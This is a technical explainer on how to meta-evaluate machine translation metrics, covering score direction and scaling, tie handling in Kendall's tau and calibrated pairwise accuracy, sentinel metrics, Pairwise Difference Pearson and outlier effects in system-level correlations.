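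Taking the absolute value of correlations also inflates the results of evaluators that are no better than chance. If an evaluator gives ten systems random scores in each of many language pairs, its average r will be close to zero, but its average |r| will be about 0.27.

A negative correlation can also come from the human judgements. The I-measure scores corrections of grammatical errors from −1 to 1, and a score below zero means that the correction made the text worse. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) report in *Grammatical Error Correction* that the first comparisons with human judgements found a weak negative correlation. Those comparisons used people's rankings of 13 versions of the same texts, and two teams that ran nearly the same experiment got very different correlations. In a later study, people scored sentences from three domains on a continuous scale. The I-measure's correlations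 were 0.82, 0.85 and 0.92, which made it the best single measure overall, so flipping its sign after the first studies would have been a mistake.

### Totals from error lists

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, turn a list of errors into a score with this formula:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor)

Each word stands for the number of errors with that severity, so one major error and two minor ones give −7. The weighting follows earlier evaluators such as GEMBA-MQM, but MQM-APE filters the list of errors. A language model lists the errors, corrects the translation for each error separately, and compares each corrected version with the original. If a correction doesn't improve the translation, MQM-APE removes that error from the list, which moves the score closer to zero.

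InstructScore, a model trained to list and explain errors, also subtracts fixed amounts for major and minor errors. In TIGERScore, the model sets the size of each penalty itself. All of these totals are zero or negative, so higher is already better and they need no negation. But a developer's own code may add up the same penalties as positive numbers, giving 7 instead of −7, and that total does need to be negated.

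Two evaluators can also score in the same direction but assign different penalties to the same error. In the formula above, the penalty for a critical error is 25 points. In WMT's 2025 gold scores, critical errors count as major, with a penalty of 5 points. If an evaluator finds exactly the error that the annotator found but labels it critical, the two scores will be 20 points apart.

### Which changes of scale are harmless

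Adding a constant to all of an evaluator's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ unchanged. A developer can therefore convert a 0–1 scale to 0–100 without affecting these correlations. To reverse MetricX so that higher scores are better, the developer can either negate the score or subtract it from 25. Both give the same correlations because the results differ only by a constant. Any cut-off needs the same conversion as the scores. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores, and therefore ρ and τ, but usually changes r.

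Clipping does change the correlation. Lu and colleagues sensibly stop their score at −25 to limit the penalty when a language model lists too many errors, but WMT's 2025 gold scores have no such floor. Suppose three translations of a long passage have gold scores of −5, −30 and −60, and an evaluator lists exactly the same errors as the expert. Clipping changes its scores to −5, −25 and −25, which ties the second and third translations and lowers r from 1 to 0.84. The formula also gives every translation with a critical error the same score, whatever other errors it has.

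Clipping penalties at zero affects the best translations. A trained model that predicts penalties may produce values slightly below zero for very good outputs. Setting these to zero makes the scores easier to interpret but removes any order among the best candidates, which is the order that matters most for reranking.

Dividing by length can offset the way penalties add up in long passages, but dividing by the output's length can reward padding. For example, a translation with 5 minor errors in 60 words has fewer errors per word than one with 4 in 40. Character-level TER, as Mathur and colleagues describe it, still divides by the output's length instead of the reference's, because short translations otherwise tend to get better scores than they should.

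Dividing by the *source's* length preserves the ranking of translations within a passage but can change the ranking of systems. Suppose system A makes one minor error in a 10-word passage and none in a 100-word passage, while system B makes none in the first and three in the second. A has fewer errors in total, but if we average the errors per word across the two passages, A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.015, so B ranks higher. Whichever method a developer prefers, the gold scores and the evaluator's scores should both use it, or the validation will partly measure the difference between the two methods.

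Normalising scores within each language (subtracting the language's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) makes no difference to correlations computed separately for each language. It can make an enormous difference when someone pools the languages. In this invented example, the evaluator orders the two translations backwards in both languages:

| | Gold scores | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|
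| Language 1 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 |
| Language 2 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 |

Across all four translations, r is 0.95 because the evaluator and the experts both give higher scores to language 1. After normalising within each language, r is −1. The normalised figure is the relevant one for choosing between translations into the same language. But normalising also removes the differences between languages, which a developer needs to find out which languages a system handles badly.

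The same applies to pooling several years of data. Kim and colleagues compare ranks within each WMT edition instead of raw MQM scores, because annotators, guidelines and types of text change from year to year.

### What a reversed score does later

A sign error missed during validation can do more damage once developers use the scores. Suppose they average two evaluators that agree perfectly except that one has its sign reversed, giving −s whenever the other gives s. The average is zero for every translation. If the scales differ, the scores do not cancel completely, and the average ranks translations in the same order as the evaluator with the wider range. That ranking may look plausible enough that nobody investigates.

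Kovacs and colleagues avoid differences in scale by averaging ranks. For each evaluator, they rank the 128 candidate translations from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), then select the candidate with the lowest average rank. Each evaluator's scores must still be ranked in the correct direction. If two evaluators agreed perfectly but one's scores were reversed, every candidate would have an average rank of 63.5 and the choice would be arbitrary.

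If reranking relies on a single evaluator whose scores are reversed, it selects the worst candidate instead of the best. If the scores of 128 candidates follow a normal distribution, the best is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about 2.6 below it. Generating more candidates normally improves the result, but with reversed scores it makes the result worse.

Training on a reversed score is even worse, because the system learns to produce bad outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes one such case. The team was training a language model to write continuations of texts that people would rate highly. The reward combined a score learned from human ratings with a KL penalty, which kept the model's language close to the original model's. While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the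 sign of the reward.

A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, since it also encourages the model to drift away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the model was trained towards the lowest possible human ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run that is going wrong.

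## Measuring agreement on individual outputs

Once the gold scores and the evaluator's scores run in the same direction, a developer has to choose a statistic to measure how well they agree. Common statistics can rank the same evaluators quite differently, and a small invented example shows why. Four systems translate one passage. An expert marks the errors under MQM, and an evaluator scores each translation from 0 to 1.

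| Translation | Gold score | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −6 | 0.60 |

Translations 1 and 2 have no errors, translation 3 has a minor one, and translation 4 has a major and a minor one.

### Distances, ranks and pairs

Pearson's r compares how far the scores lie from their means. The gold scores have a mean of −1.75, so their deviations are 1.75, 1.75, 0.75 and −4.25. The evaluator's deviations are 0.0925, 0.0825, 0.0525 and −0.2275. Multiplying the two deviations for each translation and adding the products gives 1.3125. The sums of squared deviations are 24.75 and 0.069875, and dividing 1.3125 by the square root of their product gives r = 0.998.

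Translation 4 supplies 74% of the 1.3125 because it is far from both means. As a result, r is not very sensitive to mistakes on the other three. If the evaluator swapped its scores for translations 1 and 3, it would rank a flawed translation above two flawless ones, but r would fall only to 0.97.

Spearman's ρ uses ranks, and tied items share their average rank. The gold ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4, and the evaluator's are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ρ is 0.95. After the swap, ρ is only 0.32, because translation 4 is now just one place below its neighbour.

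Kendall's τ is based on pairs. Four translations form six pairs, and each pair falls into one of five groups:

| Symbol | Pairs in this group | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | the expert and the evaluator agree on the order | 5 |
| D | they give opposite orders | 0 |
| Tₕ | only the expert's scores are tied | 1 |
| Tₘ | only the evaluator's scores are tied | 0 |
| Tₕₘ | both are tied | 0 |

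The two textbook versions of τ have the same numerator but treat ties differently:

τ-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ))

In the example, τ-a is 5/6, or 0.83, and τ-b is 5/√30, or 0.91. After the swap, they are 0.17 and 0.18.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a simpler measure, pairwise accuracy with ties:

acc_eq = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

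This is the share of pairs on which the evaluator's verdict ("better", "worse" or "equal") matches the expert's. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the example it is 5/6, because the evaluator scores translation 1 slightly higher than translation 2 and the expert does not.

### Comparing across sources or within them

With more than one passage, someone has to decide which translations to compare. Pooling puts all N × M pairs of scores into a single correlation. Grouping by source computes a correlation for each passage and averages the results:

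r (grouped) = (1/M) Σⱼ r(h(·, j), m(·, j))

Here h(·, j) and m(·, j) are the gold scores and the evaluator's scores for the N translations of passage j. One can also group by system, computing one correlation per system across all the passages it translated.

In early WMT editions, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so all comparisons were within a source and this choice did not arise. Direct assessment and MQM give every translation its own score, so in principle any two translations can be compared. WMT pooled the scores in 2021, tried all three methods in 2022, and pooled the scores again for Pearson's r in 2023.

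Pooling can give a high correlation to an evaluator that ignores the translations. Suppose the same four systems translate a second, harder passage, and the expert gives −8, −9, −12 and −15. An evaluator that uses only the source texts gives 0.9 to every translation of the first passage and 0.5 to every translation of the second. Its pooled r is 0.87. A second evaluator reproduces the expert's score differences within each passage exactly but gives both passages the same average. It would pick the right translation every time, yet its pooled r is only 0.49. Grouping by source ranks the two evaluators correctly, giving 1 to the second and 0 to the first (strictly, the first's correlation is undefined, as explained below).

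### Sentinels

This problem also occurs in real data. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators called *sentinels* to predict human scores without information they would need to do it properly. One receives only the source, one only the reference, and one only the translation. The first two have no access to the translation they are scoring. The third can assess whether the translation is fluent, but not whether it means the same as the source. A statistic that ranks any of these sentinels highly is probably flawed.

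All three use the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, trained on WMT's direct-assessment scores and then on its MQM scores up to 2022. These are some of their correlations on the Chinese–English data from WMT 2023, next to those of ordinary evaluators:

| Evaluator | Pooled r | r grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
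| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.263 |

With pooling, the source-only sentinel was in the fourth group of statistically similar evaluators, ahead of GEMBA-MQM and COMET. Grouping by system did not help because it still compares translations of different sources, and the sentinel reached 0.561. Grouping by source put the sentinel at the bottom and moved GEMBA-MQM from the seventh group to the first. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 and is not trained on human scores, so it had less chance to learn which sources are usually translated badly.

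Trained evaluators may have learned to score translations partly by cues such as length. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with those of a sentinel metric that sees only the source text (0.750) than with the expert scores (0.650). Perrella and colleagues note that similar architecture and training data explain some of this. Their evidence on length is more direct. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although annotators had rated many of these perfect or nearly perfect. GEMBA-MQM gave its top score to several translations longer than 1,200 characters.

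Long sentences full of names produce more errors, so a warning about them might help someone decide which translations to send for human review. But an evaluator can give that warning before anyone has translated the text, so it can't be used to tell which translation is better.

Grouping by source also has drawbacks. Each correlation is computed from only as many scores as there are systems, often 12 to 15, so it is noisy. In the Chinese–English data, the number of statistically distinct groups of evaluators fell from 24 with pooling to 14 with grouping by source. Perrella and colleagues also point out that grouping by source doesn't test whether an evaluator can tell good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. An evaluator could have a perfect grouped correlation even if its scores for different passages were not comparable.

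### Why ties cause trouble

Ties are common in MQM because all error-free translations have the same score. In the English–German data, 15% of pairs of translations of the same source were tied in 2020, 53% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. Overlap metrics and trained regression models rarely give two different translations the same score, but evaluators that list errors often do.

For years, WMT used versions of τ that left out every pair the humans had tied. Deutsch and colleagues name them after the years in which they appeared:

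τ₁₀ = (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ)

τ₁₃ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ₁₄ = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ)

τ₁₀ counts an evaluator's tie as a mistake, τ₁₃ ignores it, and τ₁₄ treats it as halfway between right and wrong. None of them gives credit for recognising that two translations are equally good.

τ₁₃ is easy to game. Suppose an evaluator orders 70 of 100 untied pairs correctly and 30 incorrectly, for a τ₁₃ of 0.40. It happens to be right about all 20 pairs where its scores differ most. If its developer rounds the scores so coarsely that every other pair becomes a tie, τ₁₃ rises to 1. The evaluator now offers an opinion on only a fifth of the pairs, and the statistic has no penalty for that. τ₁₄ would fall to 0.20 and τ₁₀ to −0.60.

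The textbook versions have weaknesses too. If the evaluator in the four-translation example gave 0.92 to both flawless translations, it would agree with the expert about every pair, but τ-a would stay at 0.83. No evaluator can reach a τ-a of 1 if the gold scores contain ties. τ-b would rise from 0.91 to 1, because the pair moves from Tₕ to Tₕₘ and drops out of the denominator. A correct tie therefore raises τ-b here, but only indirectly, and by an amount that depends on how well the evaluator orders the other pairs.

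τ-b has a more serious problem when an evaluator gives every translation of a passage the same score. C, D and Tₕ are then all zero, so τ-b is 0 divided by 0. Pearson's r is also 0 divided by 0, because the evaluator's scores don't vary. If the software skips undefined values when it averages over passages, an evaluator can have a difficult passage left out of its average by scoring all the translations equally. Suppose an evaluator has a τ-b of 0.8 on half the passages and 0.2 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. If it instead gave constant scores on the passages where it does badly, its reported average would be 0.8.

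Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can happen with real scores. When they sorted an evaluator's scores into equal-width buckets, its average correlation went up, even though bucketing only discards information. Counting undefined correlations as zero removes the incentive. In the example above, this would make the average 0.4.

When the *gold* scores for a passage are all the same, r and τ-b are undefined for every evaluator, so neither measure can use the passage. This excludes passages that every system translated perfectly, which are a good test of whether an evaluator reports errors that aren't there. Pairwise accuracy can use any passage with identical gold scores, because the correct answer for every pair is "equal".

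### Tie calibration

On its own, acc_eq would be unfair to evaluators with continuous scores, which hardly ever produce exact ties and would therefore get nearly all the human ties wrong. Deutsch and colleagues solve this with *tie calibration*, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every pair of translations of the same source, compute the absolute difference between the evaluator's two scores.
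2. List the candidate thresholds, which are zero and every difference from step 1. Nothing changes between one observed difference and the next, so there is no need to try other values.
3. For each candidate, count as tied all pairs whose difference is no larger than the threshold, and compute acc_eq.
4. Keep the threshold that gives the highest acc_eq, and report that accuracy.

Each evaluator gets its own threshold because the scales differ, but that threshold applies to every passage in the test set. Sorting the pairs by difference first lets the software go through them once, updating the counts as each pair becomes a tie.

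In the four-translation example, the differences are 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.32. The last column of the following table gives the result if the evaluator's scores have the wrong sign.

| Threshold | Pairs called ties | acc_eq | acc_eq with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.28 | 4 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
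| 0.31 | 5 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.32 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A threshold of 0.01 makes the two flawless translations equal and leaves the other pairs alone, which gives a perfect 6/6. (Anyone who tries this on a computer should take the threshold from the computed differences instead of typing 0.01. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.92 − 0.91 comes out very slightly above 0.01, and the pair would not count as a tie.)

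### The floor under calibrated accuracy

The last column shows a weakness of tie calibration. After a sign reversal, r becomes −0.998 and τ-b becomes −0.91, so the mistake is obvious. Calibrated accuracy is 1/6, and it can never be lower than the share of pairs that the humans tied, because a large enough threshold makes every pair a tie and so matches all the human ties. An evaluator with reversed scores, one that always gives the same score, and one that is merely very bad can all get this minimum. The direction checks described earlier must therefore come before tie calibration.

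Real floors are much higher than one-sixth, an accuracy low enough to look suspicious. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) included the source-only and reference-only sentinels in the official WMT 2024 results. Both sentinels give every translation of a given source the same score, so their accuracy is the share of translation pairs that human raters tied.

| Language pair | Constant scores | BLEU | Best evaluator |
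|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.542 |
| English–Spanish | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.689 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.561 |

BLEU's 0.431 for English–German is only 0.002 higher than the result from giving every output the same score. An evaluator that never produced a tie would have to order 75% of the untied pairs correctly to match those constant scores. BLEU almost certainly can't, so its best threshold is probably one that makes nearly every pair a tie.

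For English–Spanish, experts found so few errors that 68% of pairs were tied. An evaluator that ordered every other pair perfectly but never predicted a tie would have an accuracy of 0.32. All 26 evaluators in the official results score between 0.680 and 0.689, and these differences are too small to be a good reason for choosing one. The same accuracy can also be good in one test set and poor in another. Deutsch and colleagues report 0.534 for a constant evaluator and 0.605 for the best real one in an earlier test set, so 0.54 would have been only slightly better than a constant evaluator there, although it was the best result for English–German in 2024.

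Constant scores are also not always the right baseline. If a share t of the pairs is tied in the human scores, constant scores get t, while random scores without ties get about (1 − t)/2. Random scores are therefore better when t is below one-third. In the English–German data from 2023, with 23% ties, random scores would get about 0.38 and constant scores 0.23. A published acc_eq is much easier to interpret if the share of human ties is reported with it.

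### Evaluators with few possible scores

Perrella and colleagues found a less obvious bias, in favour of evaluators with continuous scores. They took two evaluators that score by counting errors, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, and added a tiny amount of random noise to their scores. The noise was too small to reorder translations with different scores, but it put tied translations in a random order. A fair statistic should not rank the noisy copies above the originals.

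They then resampled the Chinese–English test set to vary the share of human ties. When ties were rare, the noisy copies did significantly better than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM ranked second among the evaluators compared, and the original ranked second to last.

This is because calibration can add ties to an evaluator's scores but can't remove any. For the noisy copy, a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties, so the copy can always do about as well as the original. If fewer ties would suit the test set better, a smaller threshold leaves some of them broken. Breaking the original's ties at random improves agreement whenever fewer than a third of them are also human ties, because random ordering gets half of the remaining pairs right.

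The obvious remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data. Perrella and colleagues tried this by setting aside 20% of the test set and varying the share of ties in that portion. The ranking of evaluators changed with this share, and continuous evaluators did worse when it differed greatly from the share in the test data. They still prefer separate data, since it at least stops evaluators from fitting the test set's distribution of ties. WMT still calibrated on the test set in 2024.

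Choosing the threshold on the test set also complicates significance testing. WMT compares two evaluators with a permutation test, which randomly swaps their scores up to 1,000 times and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one. Each swap would need two new thresholds. To save time, Freitag and colleagues fixed the thresholds at the start, marked each pair as right or wrong, and permuted these marks. They found this a reasonable approximation, but small differences in acc_eq are a little less certain than the p-values indicate.

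### Correlating the differences

Pairwise accuracy also does not measure how much better one translation is than another. Ranking a flawless translation below one that lacks a comma counts as the same error as ranking it below gibberish. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the size of the difference into account but still compares only translations of the same source.

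For each pair of translations of a source, we subtract one gold score from the other to get Δh, and do the same with the evaluator's scores to get Δm. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, so that the result does not depend on which system comes first and the mean difference is zero. PDP is Pearson's r over all these differences from all the sources together:

PDP = Σ Δh Δm / √(Σ Δh² · Σ Δm²)

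DiIanni and Deutsch prove that for a single list of scores, correlating all the pairwise differences gives the same r as correlating the scores themselves. PDP is therefore 0.998 in the four-translation example. By the same algebra, when every source has the same number of translations, PDP equals the pooled correlation after subtracting each source's mean from its scores. Subtracting the means removes any credit for predicting which sources are hard. An evaluator that sees only the source gives all its translations the same score, so every difference is zero, and DiIanni and Deutsch set PDP to 0 in that case.

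PDP weights sources differently from the grouped correlation. Suppose the four systems also translate an easy passage. Three translations are perfect and the fourth is missing a comma, a minor error, so the gold scores are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. The evaluator misses the error and gives 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. Within this passage, r is −0.77, so the grouped correlation, averaged over the two passages, drops from 0.998 to 0.11. PDP hardly changes, at 0.993, because the score differences in the easy passage are tiny. Calibrated accuracy falls to 9/12 because the evaluator gets the three pairs that include the flawed translation wrong.

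### How the rankings change

DiIanni and Deutsch applied four statistics to the 26 evaluators in the English–German data from WMT 2024. These are some of the results, with ranks in brackets:

| Evaluator | r grouped by source | Pooled r | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.404 (2) | 0.459 (1) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.419 (1) | 0.437 (2) | 0.542 (1) | 0.393 (3) |
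| COMET-22 | 0.381 (4) | 0.311 (9) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.361 (7) | 0.282 (12) | 0.507 (7) | 0.319 (9) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.298 (11) | 0.306 (10) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| BLEU | 0.196 (22) | 0.149 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.000 (25) | 0.262 (13) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

The sentinel given only the translation ranks 6th under acc_eq, ahead of GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge also given the source. Under PDP, the sentinel ranks 16th. For Japanese–Chinese, it falls from 12th under acc_eq to 21st under PDP.

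For English–Spanish, however, the sentinel rises from 10th to 7th. DiIanni and Deutsch consider that ranking less reliable because so many of the translations were perfect. This is plausible, but it means that only two of the three language pairs support the claim. We also don't know where the sentinel ought to rank. If the systems in a test differ mainly in fluency, an evaluator that judges only fluency may deserve a high rank.

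A second kind of evidence comes from WMT 2023, where experts annotated the same translations three times. One round served as the gold standard, and the other two were ranked alongside the automatic evaluators. For English–German, PDP ranked the two human rounds first and second, while acc_eq ranked them fifth and eighth. If we assume that experts agree with each other more than automatic evaluators agree with experts, this favours PDP.

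PDP can also be negative, which makes it better at revealing evaluators that do worse than chance. In the same English–German data, PrismSrc, a reference-free evaluator that scores a translation by how probable a translation model finds it, had a pooled r of 0.425 but a PDP of −0.139. The WMT organisers had noticed in 2023 that its correlation was moderate at the segment level but negative at the system level. Perrella and colleagues suggested that this was because it performs poorly when comparing translations of the same source, and the negative PDP fits that explanation.

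### Many small errors or a few large ones

DiIanni and Deutsch explain the sentinel's ranks with another experiment. For each MQM error category, they built an artificial evaluator that reproduces the annotators' marks for that category and no others. They compared these evaluators' scores with the full gold scores for English–German.

| Errors found | Number of marks | Average penalty | acc_eq | PDP |
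|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 0.646 | 0.600 |
| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 | 0.038 |
| Grammar | 1,052 | 1.99 | 0.513 | 0.265 |
| Omission | 187 | 4.10 | 0.450 | 0.320 |
| Non-translation | 39 | 25 | 0.431 | 0.459 |

Across all categories, acc_eq correlated more strongly with the number of errors (Spearman's ρ of 0.66, compared with 0.40 for PDP), while PDP correlated more strongly with the average penalty (0.74, compared with 0.30 for acc_eq). Their correlations with total penalty points were similar, at 0.90 for acc_eq and 0.88 for PDP.

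The extreme cases are more worrying than these averages. A perfect punctuation checker that detected no other errors would have an acc_eq of 0.526 and would share fourth place among the 26 real evaluators. MQM gives punctuation errors almost no penalty so that they matter only between translations that are otherwise equal, but there are a great many such translations here. Punctuation errors break these ties, and acc_eq counts every broken tie in full, however small the penalty.

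PDP has the opposite problem because large differences can dominate it. It multiplies the differences together, so a gap of 25 points counts 625 times as much as a gap of 1. An evaluator that recognised the 39 hopelessly garbled segments and gave everything else the same score would have a PDP of 0.459, better than XCOMET and every other real evaluator in the table. DiIanni and Deutsch present PDP's emphasis on serious errors as an advantage, and it usually is, but a high PDP might come from a few very bad segments that any reader would have caught.

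### Noise and outliers

To compare the statistics more systematically, DiIanni and Deutsch added artificial errors to the gold scores and treated the result as an evaluator. They measured how far each statistic fell on the way from a perfect match to random guessing:

loss = (θ(Y, Y) − θ(Y, noisy Y)) / (θ(Y, Y) − θ(Y, random scores))

Here θ is the statistic and Y is the table of gold scores. A loss of 0 means that the noise had no effect, and a loss of 1 means that the statistic no longer distinguishes the noisy scores from guesses. They tried four kinds of noise:

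- With random noise on every score, PDP and pooled r lost the least.
- With a constant bonus for one system, PDP and pooled r again lost less than grouped r and acc_eq.
- With a random shift for each source, only pooled r fell, because the other three never compare different sources.
- With one score set to an extreme value, PDP and pooled r lost the most. Grouped r confines the damage to one source, and acc_eq ignores the size of the error.

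Whether these results favour PDP depends partly on what one wants from a statistic. Random noise mostly reorders translations that were nearly equal, so a statistic that ignores small differences will inevitably look robust to it. It is also not obviously good for a statistic to penalise a metric only lightly for giving one system a bonus. DiIanni and Deutsch argue that system-level statistics should detect such favouritism, and someone choosing among outputs from several systems will care about it at the segment level as well.

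They consider outliers a smaller problem than noise, because a developer can inspect the data and clip extreme scores. This is reasonable if the developer chooses the limit before seeing the results and applies it to every evaluator. Computing PDP without the non-translations is also useful, because it shows how much of the result depends on them.

PDP also assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way. If a strict annotator gives twice the penalties of a lenient one, the gold differences in the strict annotator's passages are twice as large, and those passages have more influence on the result. Grouped r avoids this problem by rescaling each passage separately.

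### Later work

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes PPSR, a related statistic that, like PDP, uses differences between systems on the same segment but is meant for comparing whole systems. It classes PDP as a pooled statistic because PDP puts all the differences into a single correlation. PDP is pooled in that sense, but it avoids the main fault of pooling raw scores because it has already removed the differences between sources.

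No single statistic has become standard. IWSLT chose τ-b for its 2026 track on speech translation to measure how well an evaluator selects the best translation of a given source. τ-b is simple and needs no threshold, and its sign reveals reversed scores. Researchers who use it should still state how many passages had undefined correlations and how they handled them.

### Choosing a statistic for a purpose

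For reranking, τ-b or acc_eq grouped by source makes sense. WMT dropped Pearson's r in 2024 because, as Freitag and colleagues argued, people use evaluators to rank systems or translations much more often than to estimate an absolute score. But reranking uses only the top candidate, while τ-b and acc_eq give equal weight to pairs near the bottom. A developer can measure the loss directly as the average gap between the gold score of the best candidate and that of the candidate the evaluator picks. In the four-translation example, the gap is 0. It rises to 1 if the evaluator swaps its scores for translations 1 and 3, and to 6 if its scores are reversed.

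For training rewards, the size of score differences usually matters as well as their order, so PDP is more informative than acc_eq. A reward that gives high scores to mistranslations will do much more harm than one that is slightly wrong about commas. Examining very bad outputs separately keeps them from determining the result on their own.

When comparing evaluators without a particular use in mind, it's best to report both acc_eq and PDP, along with the share of human ties. An evaluator that ranks much higher under acc_eq may be good mainly at catching small, frequent errors, while one that ranks much higher under PDP may be strongest at spotting the worst outputs. Recomputing both measures for each error severity would show whether the explanation is right.

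Filtering needs a single cut-off for all sources, which statistics that compare translations only within a source can't test. Pooled r can test it if the comparison includes a source-only sentinel to show how much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the texts. A better test is to apply the intended cut-off to the annotated data and count how many translations with major errors get through and how many good ones the filter blocks.

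## Measuring agreement on the ranking of systems

Agreement is usually much higher for system means than for single outputs, because averaging reduces random noise. Suppose the true quality of a group of systems has a standard deviation of 2 points, and an evaluator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to every score. If each system translates one segment, the evaluator's scores correlate with true quality at about 0.20. With 400 segments, the standard deviation of the noise in each mean falls to 0.5 points and the correlation rises to 0.97, although the evaluator is no better. Averaging also reduces noise in the gold scores.

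Averaging each system's scores leaves very few numbers to correlate. Fifteen systems and 400 segments give 6,000 translations but only 15 pairs of means. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined WMT's 2019 data, which typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1.

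The WMT organisers worried that evaluators might fail on strong systems, because in 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation fell towards zero or below as they removed the weaker systems. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in small groups of weak and middling systems, so much of the drop may come from calculating the correlation over a few systems of nearly equal quality.

### One very bad system

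In this invented example, four systems are close together and one is terrible:

| System | Gold mean | Evaluator's mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 72 |
| B | 82 | 70 |
| C | 81 | 73 |
| D | 80 | 71 |
| E | 40 | 30 |

Across A, B, C and D, Pearson's r is exactly 0. Adding E raises it to 0.996, because E is so far from both means that it supplies 80% of the numerator. The evaluator correctly identifies E as terrible, which is obvious without it, but is useless for choosing among the other four.

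WMT's 2019 data contain cases almost as extreme. Mathur and colleagues computed these correlations with and without outlying systems:

| Language pair | Evaluator | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gujarati–English | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

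YiSi-2 compares the output with the source instead of a reference. For English–German, two of the 22 systems accounted for its entire correlation. Including those two also made the gap between BLEU and YiSi-1 look much smaller.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the systems' gold means s:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

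They remove any system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 81 and the MAD is 1.483, so E has a z of −27.6 and A has a z of 1.3. The more familiar method of counting standard deviations from the mean would miss E, because E lowers the mean to 73.2 and raises the standard deviation to 18.6, which leaves it only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean.

The rule deliberately does not use the evaluator's scores, because a system on which the evaluator and the humans disagree badly may be the best evidence of a fault in the evaluator. Even so, removing outliers can hide such faults. For example, YiSi-2's correlation for English–Russian was very negative because YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a very bad system. It is safest to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

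### Counting correct decisions

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the evaluator and the humans prefer the same system. It ignores the size of the differences. In the example, the evaluator gets 3 of the 6 pairs among A, B, C and D right, the same as random guessing would on average. With E included, it gets 7 of 10. The outlier still raises the score, but far less than it raised r. One outlier among N systems appears in 2/N of the pairs, so its influence shrinks as more systems are added.

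Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, proposed this statistic partly because an evaluator's scale can vary between languages. COMET's score differences, for example, had different ranges for translation into and out of English. Pooling them in one correlation would be misleading, but correct decisions can be added up across any number of languages. The data came from Microsoft, where bilingual annotators had scored translations from 0 to 100 between 2018 and 2021. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

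| Evaluator | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference | 541 closer pairs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| BERTScore | 78.3 | 92.2 | 81.0 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 74.3 |
| Prism-src | 73.4 | 85.3 | 77.4 |

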